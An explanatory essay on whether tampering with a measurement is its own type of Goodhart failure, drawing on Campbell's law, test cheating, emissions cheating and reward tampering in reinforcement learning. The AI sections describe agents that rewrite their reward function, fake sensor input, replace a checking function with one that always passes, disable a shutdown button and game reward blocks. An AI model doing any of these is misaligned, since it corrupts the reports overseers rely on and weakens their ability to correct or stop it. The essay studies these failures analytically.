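# Is Tampering with a Measurement a Separate Kind of Goodhart Failure?

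## Goodhart's law, its four types and the measurement channel

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop working as a guide once it becomes a target. For example, a school system that wants children to learn but cannot observe learning directly might try to raise test scores, which have usually risen and fallen with learning. The scores may then rise without any improvement in learning, because teachers drilled pupils in exam technique or somebody altered the marks. Researchers have sorted these failures into types, but they disagree about whether altering the marks fits an existing type or needs its own. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems can often access the files and programs that score them.

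### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure whose link with national income had looked steadiest. By 1975 many of those links had broken down. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that in most countries the breakdown looked worst for the measure the authorities had chosen. The oil shock and the housing boom could explain some general decline, but they could hardly explain why the chosen measure seemed to fare worst.

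At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart stated the pattern as a rule, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. He meant the rule as a "humorous, throwaway line". The wording most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

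Goodhart's original account also includes a seldom-repeated remark about the authorities that set a target and read the measure. They often want to show that they have met the target, so they may hold back when they notice the regulated firms manipulating the outcome.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more usable definition than that half-joking remark. It says that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here G is the goal, meaning what the person or body in charge really wants, and M is the metric, the number that stands in for it. Both assign a value to every possible state of the world s. The regulator (the paper's term for whoever is optimising) has no direct access to G(s) and has to act on M(s), for instance by accepting only states where M(s) ≥ c, for some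 threshold c. While the relationship holds, raising c raises G. A Goodhart effect is any way in which the optimisation weakens that relationship.

On that definition, raising M by corrupting a sensor is a Goodhart effect. Stuart Armstrong makes the same point in *Defining AI wireheading*. He uses "wireheading" to mean taking control of the measuring system, and says every case of it falls under Goodhart's law because it maximises a proxy in place of the intended objective. The dispute is about what kind of Goodhart effect tampering is.

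### Four types

Garrabrant had already distinguished four mechanisms in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using mostly examples from basketball, where height is a rough proxy for skill.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In the simplest model, M = G + X, where X is noise. If G and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of G given M = m is m·σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_X). The candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, but with equal variances a candidate who scores 10 is worth 5 on average. In Garrabrant's example, which uses height as a proxy for basketball ability, the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse.

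*Extremal Goodhart.* The relationship between M and G can break down at very high values of M. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a geometric version, in which M and G tend to rise together across points confined to a disc. In a small sample, the point with the highest M will probably have a high G too, but in a vast sample that point lies at the far edge of the disc, where M is at its maximum and G is zero.

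*Causal Goodhart.* M and G are correlated, but M does not cause G, so raising M in a way that bypasses the source of the correlation leaves G unchanged. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a wind-speed model for siting windmills, where building enough windmills in one area changes the wind. They divide this type into three subtypes. One of these, metric manipulation, covers setting M directly while everything else stays the same, as when a teacher changes grades.

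In *adversarial Goodhart*, somebody with different aims learns which metric you use and exploits it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant thinks this is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's law in its original setting, monetary policy.

The teacher's altered grades illustrate causal Goodhart and the player's invented inches illustrate adversarial Goodhart, although both people entered a false number. Manheim and Garrabrant add in a footnote that the grades example holds only if the teacher is the regulator; a teacher working under somebody else's metric is a different case. Their four types are defined by how the pressure acts and who applies it, not by whether the number went wrong in the world or on the way to the report. An instrument can also go wrong without anyone touching it. Manheim and Garrabrant count wind gauges that read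 too low beyond their design limits as extremal Goodhart. The fourfold scheme remains a standard reference, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still uses it to introduce the subject.

### Selecting and intervening

Causal Goodhart rests on a distinction that is easiest to see with a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms. The needle does not bring storms. Go through a year of records, pull out the days with low readings, and you'll find more storms than usual among them. That is selection. Now toss a coin each morning and, on heads, push the needle down by hand. Those days will be no stormier than the rest. That is intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example to separate real causes from mere correlates, since the correlation disappears when the experimenter sets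 the dial independently of the pressure. In symbols,

P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm),

where "do" marks a value that somebody has imposed.

The technical idea of an intervention is narrower than the everyday one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its normal causes and leaves every other causal relation unchanged. On a causal diagram, this means "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. The intervention can still change the variable's effects, but not its causes or things that merely share a cause with it. So if G helps to produce M, or if some third factor produces both, setting M to a high value by intervention does not change G.

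Garrabrant offers a test based on this. Causal Goodhart goes away if you only sample cases that happen to have a high M and never bring a high M about. A programmer who picks the best of several algorithms by their scores on test inputs is safe from it, because picking an algorithm does not change how well it performs. (The programmer is not safe from regressional Goodhart, and the winner's score will probably flatter it.)

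An intervention need not touch a measuring instrument. The windmill builders changed the wind, and every wind gauge in the area could have kept working perfectly. The argument for classifying tampering as causal Goodhart gets much of its appeal from the example of pushing a barometer's needle, which happens to be both a textbook intervention and tampering with an instrument.

### Rewards, and where they come from

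Much of the recent argument concerns AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* acts in an *environment* over a series of steps. At each step, the agent chooses an *action*, the environment's *state* changes, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. It learns to maximize its total reward over time. Often it has no access to the full state and works from an *observation*, such as a camera image. The *reward function* is the rule or program that computes the reward from information about the world. For example, a can-collecting robot might receive +1 for each can it picks up and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. The reward corresponds to M, and what the designers wanted corresponds to G.

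In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook places the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control, regardless of what the agent knows about the other side. A robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment. The computation of reward also lies outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This assumption is harmless for a program that learns chess, but nothing in the mathematics enforces it on a real machine.

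In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) start from the possibility that the stipulation fails. They point out that the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, which a capable agent might reach. They therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives.

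Everything between the state of the world and that final number makes up the *measurement channel*. In general it runs like this:

state of the world → sensor → record → scoring rule → reported number

A compact version of Everitt and colleagues' notation puts the chain into one line:

R = R(O(S; Θ^O); Θ^R)

S is the state and O is the observation. Θ^O is whatever determines how the observation relates to the relevant facts, and Θ^R is whatever determines the scoring. An agent can therefore raise R by changing S, Θ^O or Θ^R. *Gaming* is changing S in a way that the scoring rule rewards but the designers would not. *Input tampering* is pushing Θ^O outside its intended range. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. *Reward-function tampering* is changing Θ^R. In one imagined case, an agent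 that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes itself an update that always gives the maximum reward.

### The caretaker and the thermometer

The three symbols are harder to tell apart in a real building than on paper. Suppose the owners of a block of flats want the common room warm, and pay the caretaker a bonus for every day the temperature log shows 20 °C. One cold morning the room is at 14 °C. The caretaker can get the bonus in four ways.

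| What the caretaker does | Room | Thermometer bulb | Reading | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heats the room | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Heats only the air round the thermometer | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Holds a lighter to the thermometer | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rewrites the log | 14 | 14 | 14 | 20 |

The log shows 20 in every case, but the owners get what they wanted in only one. Everyone would call rewriting the log tampering, and most people would say the same of using the lighter. Yet the lighter's row is identical to the row for the warmed air, which looks more like gaming because the caretaker changed the world by warming a few litres of air, and the thermometer correctly showed the temperature of the air around it. With the lighter, the thermometer also correctly shows the temperature of its own bulb.

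Everitt and colleagues face the same problem with a camera. If an agent holds a picture in front of the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state of the world has not changed. They still count this as tampering because the image has lost its intended relation to the facts that matter for the task. By that standard, warming the air is also tampering if the owners meant the reading to follow the room, but inspecting the thermometer can't reveal what they meant. Everitt and colleagues are also not entirely consistent about the boundary between gaming and tampering. They exclude gaming from reward tampering near the start of their paper, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming.

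People who agree on every entry in the table can still disagree about where a new kind of failure begins. Some see no new kind, since the last three acts are all interventions that raise M without raising G. Others say it begins at the lighter, or only at the log, where the caretaker stops changing the temperature and starts changing the report of it. Others hold that where it begins depends on who is describing the system. Campbell's law, an older relative of Goodhart's, names both the corruption of an indicator and the distortion of what it monitors.

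The AI literature of 2026 does not agree on how to classify tampering either. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools 92,761 examples from eleven datasets, lists reward tampering as a separate form. Its example is a model that, instead of solving number puzzles, replaces the checking function with one that always passes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a broader class that includes both rewritten tests and "camera-angle hacks", which do not require touching the camera. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from exploited environments but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contrasts agents that work within a fixed evaluation system with agents that degrade it. Degrading here means producing work that is hard to assess, and the paper expressly excludes modifying the evaluator's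 code. Replacing the checking function is a clear case of tampering, but it fits neither side of that contrast.

The distinctions between the types matter mainly because Garrabrant attached a remedy to each. For regressional Goodhart, he suggests choosing a proxy that tracks the goal more closely, and for extremal Goodhart, stopping short of extreme values. For causal Goodhart, he suggests checking whether the metric really causes the goal before intervening on it. For adversarial Goodhart, keeping the metric secret might help, though he doubts that this would work against very capable adversaries. The caretaker's tricks also call for different remedies. Putting thermometers in every corner would make the lighter and the pocket of warm air much less useful but would not protect the log, and locking the log would not make the lighter any less effective.

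Tampering should be a separate category if knowing that a number rose through the measurement channel helps people predict what the agent will do next, or work out how to stop it, better than the four existing types do.

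## Campbell's distinction between corrupting an indicator and distorting a process

At about the time Goodhart was watching monetary targets fail, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell surveyed evaluation research, a young field that tested whether social programmes, such as a new school scheme or policing policy, had the effects their backers promised. Most of his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), is about research methods, but a few pages near the end, headed "Corrupting Effect of Quantitative Indicators", contain the sentence now known as Campbell's law.

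Campbell described "two laws". He thought that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the harder people will try to falsify or bend it, and the more its use will damage the activity it was meant to track. For example, a police clerk corrupts an indicator by leaving burglaries out of the register, whereas a detective distorts a process by neglecting murders because burglaries are quicker to solve.

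Later writers often treat the two halves of Campbell's sentence as one claim. Nichols and Berliner (2005), in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, quote the sentence as a single "principle" and offer hundreds of news stories as evidence for it. Their categories cover both a Texas administrator who gave weak pupils wrong ID numbers so that their scores would not count and teachers who dropped art and creative writing to drill for tests. They also include a company that marked 440,000 tests incorrectly, apparently by mistake.

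Campbell's own cases show that corrupting an indicator and distorting a process correspond only partly to tampering and gaming, so his distinction is not the same as the one in dispute.

### Campbell's cases

Campbell warns that his evidence is "predominantly anecdotal". He begins with voting and census figures from Chicago. The vote count was protected by elaborate precautions and the census by few, yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the vote count. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. The comparison helps explain when corruption occurs, but not how, because Campbell does not say whether he meant stuffing ballot boxes, which falsifies the count, or buying votes, which leaves an accurate count of votes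 that people sold.

Some jurisdictions judged police by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solve. A department that records 100 burglaries and solves 20 can raise its rate from 20% to 25% by solving five more or by dropping 20 unsolved complaints from its records. Drawing on a 1966 book by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell describes officers who did not record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the case. This was hard to check because nobody else kept a record of the complaints. Campbell also thought the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because police under-recorded crimes or classified them as less serious. In these examples the records are false, but the police work may not have changed.

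The clearance rate also affected plea bargaining. A burglar whom the police caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the lighter the sentence. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. Five false confessions would also raise the imaginary department's clearance rate from 20% to 25%. Such a bargain both corrupts the indicator, by putting false entries in the register, and distorts the administration of justice, by rewarding criminals for claiming more crimes.

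In Campbell's account, Soviet factories distorted production without falsifying anything. A nail factory made its largest nails when planners set targets by weight, and its smallest when they set targets by number of items. When planners used monetary value, factories stuck to one product to avoid the delay of retooling. Campbell describes a similar effect in an American employment office. Staff rushed their interviews when managers counted the cases they handled, and concentrated on the people who were easiest to place when managers counted job placements.

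In Texarkana, private contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. The pupils did know those answers, so their marks were accurate, but nobody could any longer infer from a few dozen questions what else they had learned. The contractors replied that their contract defined the goal as a higher score on that one test, which amounts to saying that M and G were the same. Most people thought it scandalous anyway. Campbell also reports rumours that contractors and schools elsewhere gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, or taught only the lowest scorers, since many of those would do better next time by chance. Teaching only the lowest scorers deliberately exploits the statistics of regressional Goodhart.

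Campbell's last example is the body count in Vietnam. The American military adopted it as a cautious replacement for inflated estimates of enemy dead, then began judging battalions by it. Campbell argues that this made having bodies to count a new goal for soldiers, and he connects it with the massacre at My Lai. He may be attributing too much to a reporting target, but the example helps separate the cases because the bodies were real, even though counting villagers as enemy dead was false.

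| Case | Was the recorded figure true? | Did the work itself get worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints left out, crimes downgraded | No | Not necessarily |
| Burglars' false confessions | No | Yes |
| Teaching the test questions | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet nails | Yes | Yes |
| Body counts | The bodies were real, the label often false | Yes |

The table uses a narrower idea of a corrupted indicator than Campbell does. He says that test scores lose their value as indicators once they become the goal of teaching, even if every score is correct. For him, an indicator can be corrupted because somebody enters a false figure or because a true figure stops being informative. The weight of nails, for example, was accurate but did not show whether builders could get the nails they needed. Only the false figure comes from tampering with the measurement channel. Campbell's two harms, corrupting an indicator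 and distorting a process, therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the mechanisms that cause them.

Distorting a process usually corrupts the indicator too, because a number tends to become less informative when people change their work to improve it. But an indicator can also be corrupted while the process stays the same, as when a clerk loses a complaint and every detective carries on as before. Such cases are the closest Campbell comes to a separate category of tampering. His evidence for them is thin, and later researchers have provided much better evidence.

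### Changed answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often teachers and administrators in Chicago cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test. School staff had plenty of opportunity to cheat, because the exams usually arrived a week or two early and staff "cleaned" the answer sheets afterwards by rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones.

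The two economists looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and sagged the next, since a changed answer leaves no knowledge behind. They ranked each class's average gain against all the others, as a percentile between 0 and 1, and computed

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next would get 0.95² + 0.90², or about 1.71 out of a possible 2. They also looked for suspicious patterns of answers. If fifteen weak pupils all answer the last five questions correctly, which are usually the hardest, somebody has probably helped them.

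Either pattern can occur by chance. The two were largely unrelated in most classes, but the jump-and-sag pattern became sharply more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the relationship in the other classes to estimate how often the pattern would occur by chance in this group, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoffs, they found cheating on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year. They give 4–5% as a minimum because the method misses much of the cheating. In a trial where they changed six answers for half of a class, it detected the changes less than 60% of the time.

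In spring 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that ruled out cheating. In the classes they suspected most, reading scores had risen 28.8 points since the previous year on the original test, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest the gain was 12.6 points. In other classes that had made large gains but had no suspicious answers, the gain was 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest. The contrast was smaller in mathematics, where the gain fell from 30.0 to 19.3 points in the suspected classes and from 28.8 to 25.5 in the others.

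Jacob and Levitt could also test Campbell's claim that using a number more heavily leads to more corruption. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. It then stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below average, the rate of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points with the probation policy and by about 0.65 with the promotion policy, from a base of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. Within cheating classrooms, teachers were also less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count in the official figures.

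This is good evidence that people with something at stake will corrupt a record, but weaker evidence about how they do it. Jacob and Levitt saw only the students' answers, not the answer sheets, and they admit that they cannot tell a teacher who changed answers afterwards from one who supplied them during the test or taught the exam's questions in advance, as the Texarkana contractors did. Cheating was no more common when the school system reused an old test form, which suggests that teaching from old tests explains little of it. But changing answers and teaching leaked questions can still produce the same pattern in the scores.

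### Car exhaust and city air

Volkswagen's emissions software may be the most famous case of cheating a measurement, but it is a surprisingly poor example of a corrupted sensor. The company's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice describes how it worked. In about 2006, supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the published driving pattern of the official test. The car met the limit during a test, but on the road it switched to a mode in which the emissions controls did far less, and it sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Engineers later made the software also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen on a test bench. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States had software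 of this kind.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) uncovered the discrepancy in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable analysers on board. Over five set routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. On a laboratory test bench, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well within the limit.

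Volkswagen altered the car and left the laboratory's analyser alone. The analyser correctly measured the exhaust, which really was clean during the test. The caretaker who warms the air around the thermometer does much the same thing, as does Everitt and colleagues' agent when it puts a picture in front of the camera. Volkswagen's test result was still a corrupted indicator in Campbell's sense, because it was no longer any guide to pollution on the road. A rule that tampering requires somebody to touch the instrument or the record would miss this case. The case also shows that a number going wrong without any change in the ordinary work doesn't prove that somebody altered the channel.

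Air monitoring in China provides a clearer example of false records. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, used the fact that cities automated their monitoring on different days. They compared reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of particles in the air, just before and just after each switch. Reported levels rose by 35% immediately and stayed there. Installing a monitor does not change the air, so the earlier figures must have been too low, by about a quarter if the automated ones are right. They also found that underreporting was worse in cities with lower incomes and dirtier air.

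After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. This suggests that the false figures had misled residents who were deciding how to protect themselves, a harm that Campbell's sentence leaves out. The figures could do this harm without changing how any factory operated.

### Which remedy goes with which harm

Campbell wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption in the past and to build what had worked into institutions. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and the teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle. Both safeguards mainly address a corrupted indicator, because they let someone who gains nothing from raising the number examine it. But the Texarkana evaluator uncovered a way of teaching rather than a forged score, and an outsider who sees only the scores could easily miss that.

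Using several imperfect indicators at once is mainly a remedy for a distorted process. A factory with targets for the weight, number and value of its nails can't meet them all just by making enormous ones. Campbell expected using several indicators to help, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about performance measures in 1956, doubted it. It helps against false records only if different people keep the records, because a clerk who keeps them all can falsify them all.

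Campbell also suggested studying indicators that seemed fairly immune to distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a poor model, because he had just attributed its honesty to the fact that hardly anyone used it. The cost-of-living index is more promising, since the government already used it in some decisions. He also urged evaluators to judge policies and never individual administrators or clients. That would reduce both corruption and distortion by lowering the stakes, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs to know which school or officer is doing badly.

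The later cases support choosing a remedy according to where the number goes wrong. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary exam security, like the SAT's, could greatly reduce cheating at fairly low cost. They were much less hopeful about preventing the other things schools do to raise scores. Other researchers had found schools giving pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during testing, and securing the answer sheets would prevent neither practice. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists remedies with roughly the opposite strengths, including keeping the metric secret, randomising it, or choosing it afterwards. Secret questions would have ruined the Texarkana contractors' plan, but they would do little to prevent tampering by staff who handle the answer sheets after the test. Manheim treats "non-corruptibility" as a separate requirement for a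 good metric, and first asks who can change the data.

Outside monitors can fail as well. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies a Chinese reform that assigned pollution monitoring to third parties. After business transactions with the newly assigned monitor, reported pollution fell, and so did enforcement against nearby polluting firms. Automation had made the figures harder for local officials to falsify, but the incentive for low figures remained. Campbell's explanation of the Chicago vote applies here too, since the monitor's readings had become worth corrupting.

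### Campbell's law as adversarial Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law under adversarial Goodhart because, as they explain in a footnote, agents try to corrupt the measure. There is a good case for putting it there. In nearly all of Campbell's examples, the person who spoils the number is not the person who relies on it, and he explains the contrast between votes and the census by what people stood to gain. Chicago's teachers also cheated more when the stakes rose. If the question is when to expect trouble, it makes sense to classify by whether somebody has a motive to cause it.

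However, the classification loses Campbell's distinction completely, as its mathematical model shows. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an irrelevant extra. An agent with its own goal, G_A, selects for M_A = G_A · X. For example, a university might admit students by a test score, which reflects learning (G_R) plus skill at taking tests (X). A tutoring firm wants its most loyal customers admitted (G_A), so it puts forward customers who are both loyal and good at tests.

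Suppose loyalty is independent of learning and of knack. Then

Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[X] · Var(G_A).

If X averages zero among all candidates, the covariance is zero, and the firm's way of choosing candidates is uncorrelated with what it wants. Among candidates who pass the university's cutoff, X averages more than zero because being good at tests helped them pass. The university's selection therefore makes the covariance positive, which helps the firm get what it wants.

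Manheim and Garrabrant call this model "Campbell's Law", but neither of Campbell's harms has to occur in it. Every test score is correct, nobody teaches or studies differently, and the firm only chooses whom to put forward. In another footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant add that agents could alter the causal structure instead, but doubt that the difference is critical to the dynamics. That may be right for predicting whom the university admits, but the difference matters a good deal to somebody deciding whether to lock up the answer sheets or rewrite the exam. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what the older laws originally described.

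Most of Campbell's examples fit better under another heading in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In this model, the regulator rewards the agent for raising the metric, M_R, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus M_R. The agent then raises M_R through some cause that the regulator had ignored. This describes the Soviet factories and the Texarkana contractors, who had been given a reason to care about the number, and also a teacher who changes students' answers. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the basic cobra effect as causal Goodhart by way of metric manipulation. This puts the altered answer sheet in the same category as the bred cobras, even though the answer sheet was a false record and the dead cobras were real.

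## The view that tampering is a form of causal Goodhart

A good reason to put the altered answer sheet and the bred cobras in the same category is that in both cases somebody raised a number without changing what it stood for. The pupils had learned nothing more, and the streets had no fewer snakes. People who hold this view see corrupting a sensor or a log as one more way of intervening on a metric, which causal Goodhart already covers.

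### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart according to where the regulator intervenes. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "helps to cause".

In the *shared cause* case (G ← X → M), the regulator sets X, which affects both the goal and the metric. Suppose pupils take two tests, and those who do well on one usually do well on the other, partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, scores on both may go up, but differences in that skill no longer explain much of the variation in scores, so one score becomes a poorer guide to the other. The outcome may still be better than if the teacher had done nothing.

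In the *intermediary* case (G → X → M), the regulator sets X, which lies between the goal G and the metric M. M can then rise while G stays the same, and the two are now independent.

In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets M directly, like the teacher who changes grades, so M's earlier dependence on G no longer matters.

The caretaker's tricks fit this scheme easily. Warming the air around the thermometer and holding a lighter to it both change something on the causal path from the room's temperature to the log, while rewriting the log changes the metric directly. One attraction of the view is that nobody has to decide whether using the lighter counts as tampering.

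These subtypes describe a regulator that spoils its own metric, but most of the tampering people worry about is done by someone who stands to gain a reward. The cobra effect extends the scheme to these people, because an agent with an incentive to raise M can use any of the three interventions. A teacher who alters grades does the same thing to them whether or not a bonus is at stake. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate label, the "non-causal cobra effect", for agents that only apply selection pressure, as a head teacher might by admitting only children who already test well.

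### Reading a metric and setting it

A small calculation shows why it matters whether somebody intervened. Let G have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let M = G + noise, where the noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. Everything is normally distributed. Anyone who sees M = 3 should expect

E[G | M = 3] = 3 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4.

The missing 0.6 is the ordinary regressional effect. Now suppose somebody sets M to 3. M no longer depends on G, so

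E[G | do(M = 3)] = E[G] = 0.

A person who sees the 3 without knowing where it came from will still expect 2.4.

The other two subtypes can produce exactly the same historical records. For the intermediary subtype, let X = G + noise of variance 0.2, and M = X + noise of variance 0.05. The noise variances still add up to 0.25, so the expected G after seeing M = 3 is 2.4, as before. But setting X to 3 raises the average M to 3 and leaves the expected G at 0.

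In the shared-cause case, let X have mean 0 and variance 1.2. Let M = X + noise of variance 0.05, and G = (5/6)X + noise of variance 1/6. As before, G has variance 1, M has variance 1.25, and their covariance is 1. Setting X to 3 again makes the expected M 3, but the expected G is now 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

| What somebody does | Average M | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| Sees M = 3 and changes nothing | 3 | 2.4 |
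| Sets the shared cause to 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sets the intermediary to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sets M to 3 | 3 | 0 |

A regulator whose only information was years of paired records of G and M could not tell which of the three systems it had. If it intervened on X expecting an improvement of about 2.4, it might get 2.5 or no improvement, depending on the system.

Some of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law covers only the top row of the table. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. At one extreme, M stays informative and G moves toward its maximum, while at the other, which the paper calls "strong" Goodhart, G moves toward its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy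 between metric and goal. If enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, choosing the highest M can do harm.

The noise in the example has thin tails, so selecting a higher M keeps raising the expected G, and a case with M = 10 would have an expected G of 8. The zeros in the table therefore come entirely from setting a variable downstream of G, not from noise or extreme values. This is the best evidence for the view, because the same result follows from forging a log as from any other act that sets a number without changing what the number represents.

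### An extra arrow into the metric

In 2019 AI safety researchers extended the scheme from regulators to artificial agents by matching the four Goodhart types to a list of known safety problems. In their notation, U* is the designers' true objective and U is the proxy that the agent maximises, so U* corresponds to G and U to M. They drew tampering as

U* → U ← W.

W is any variable that affects U without involving U*, and tampering means acting on W. W could be the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback used to train it, or the parameters that determine what the agent observes. W could also be the status of a shutdown button, since an agent that receives no reward while switched off could increase its total reward by disabling the button. In one example, designers want an agent to carry diamonds to a goal area. The agent changes the reward function to reward rocks, and its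 reward goes up even though it has delivered no more diamonds.

Manheim and Garrabrant had already drawn the same graph for the cobra effect, with the extra arrow coming from the cause that the regulator had ignored. Supporters of the view can therefore say that the reward function's parameters play the same role for the diamond carrier as snake breeding did for the people of colonial India.

The 2019 mapping calls gaming extremal and tampering causal because the two problems enter at different stages of the design. The designers begin with what they want and choose the best approximation that their formal language allows. The gap between the two produces regressional Goodhart. They then write an actual reward function, which may fall short of that best approximation, and this gap produces extremal Goodhart. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game goes in circles, hitting the same reward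 blocks. The program gives rewards exactly as its designers specified, but they wrongly assumed that points would track good racing even for an agent that maximized points. Finally, the written reward function is turned into running code. If a bug lets the agent overwrite its reward, the code no longer does what the designers wrote, and the mapping classifies this gap as causal.

This is a clear reason for separating gaming from tampering, but it isn't in the graph, because hitting blocks also raises U without going through U*. If W is "blocks hit", the boat fits the diagram as well as the diamond carrier does. The distinction between selecting and intervening doesn't separate the two cases either, because the boat also acts on the world. They differ in whether the scoring program still runs as its designers intended, which is a fact about the design. The mapping's creators were themselves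 unsure where regressional Goodhart ends and extremal Goodhart begins. They also thought adversarial Goodhart could occur at any stage, because an adversary can exploit any gap.

A supporter of the causal view could drop the claim that gaming is extremal and say only that gaming and tampering are both interventions that raise M and bypass G. Research on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to algorithms that score them, takes roughly this position. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) treats each person's response as an intervention in a causal model. The response is improvement if it changes the target for the better, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. For example, if a lender favours applicants with several bank accounts, one applicant might open three accounts and never use them, while another might invent three on the form. Both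 are gaming, because neither has become more likely to repay.

According to *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023), people are gaming only if the features they change are not direct or indirect causes of the target in the causal graph. The features may share a cause with the target, but only under the modeling assumption that nobody can change that cause. The assumption is needed because anyone who can set the shared cause in the worked example raises G to 2.5, which is improvement rather than gaming.

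### The end of the chain

The causal view also suggests an argument that tampering is only an extreme case of ordinary causal Goodhart. Suppose the owners want a warm common room, and a single boiler heats both the room and the wall where the thermometer hangs. If the caretaker turns up the boiler, the room and the reading both get warmer. If he puts a heater in the thermometer's corner, the reading rises a good deal and the room warms a little. Holding a lighter to the thermometer warms only the bulb, and rewriting the log warms nothing. At each step he intervenes closer to the reported number and warms the room less, until the log contains no information about the room. None of these steps seems to introduce a new kind of cause.

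A record can also lose its connection with the goal gradually if somebody falsifies only part of it. In the worked example, cases with an honest 3 average 2.4 on G. If half of the recorded 3s are honest and somebody assigned the rest at random, the average falls to 1.2. If only one in ten is honest, it falls to 0.24.

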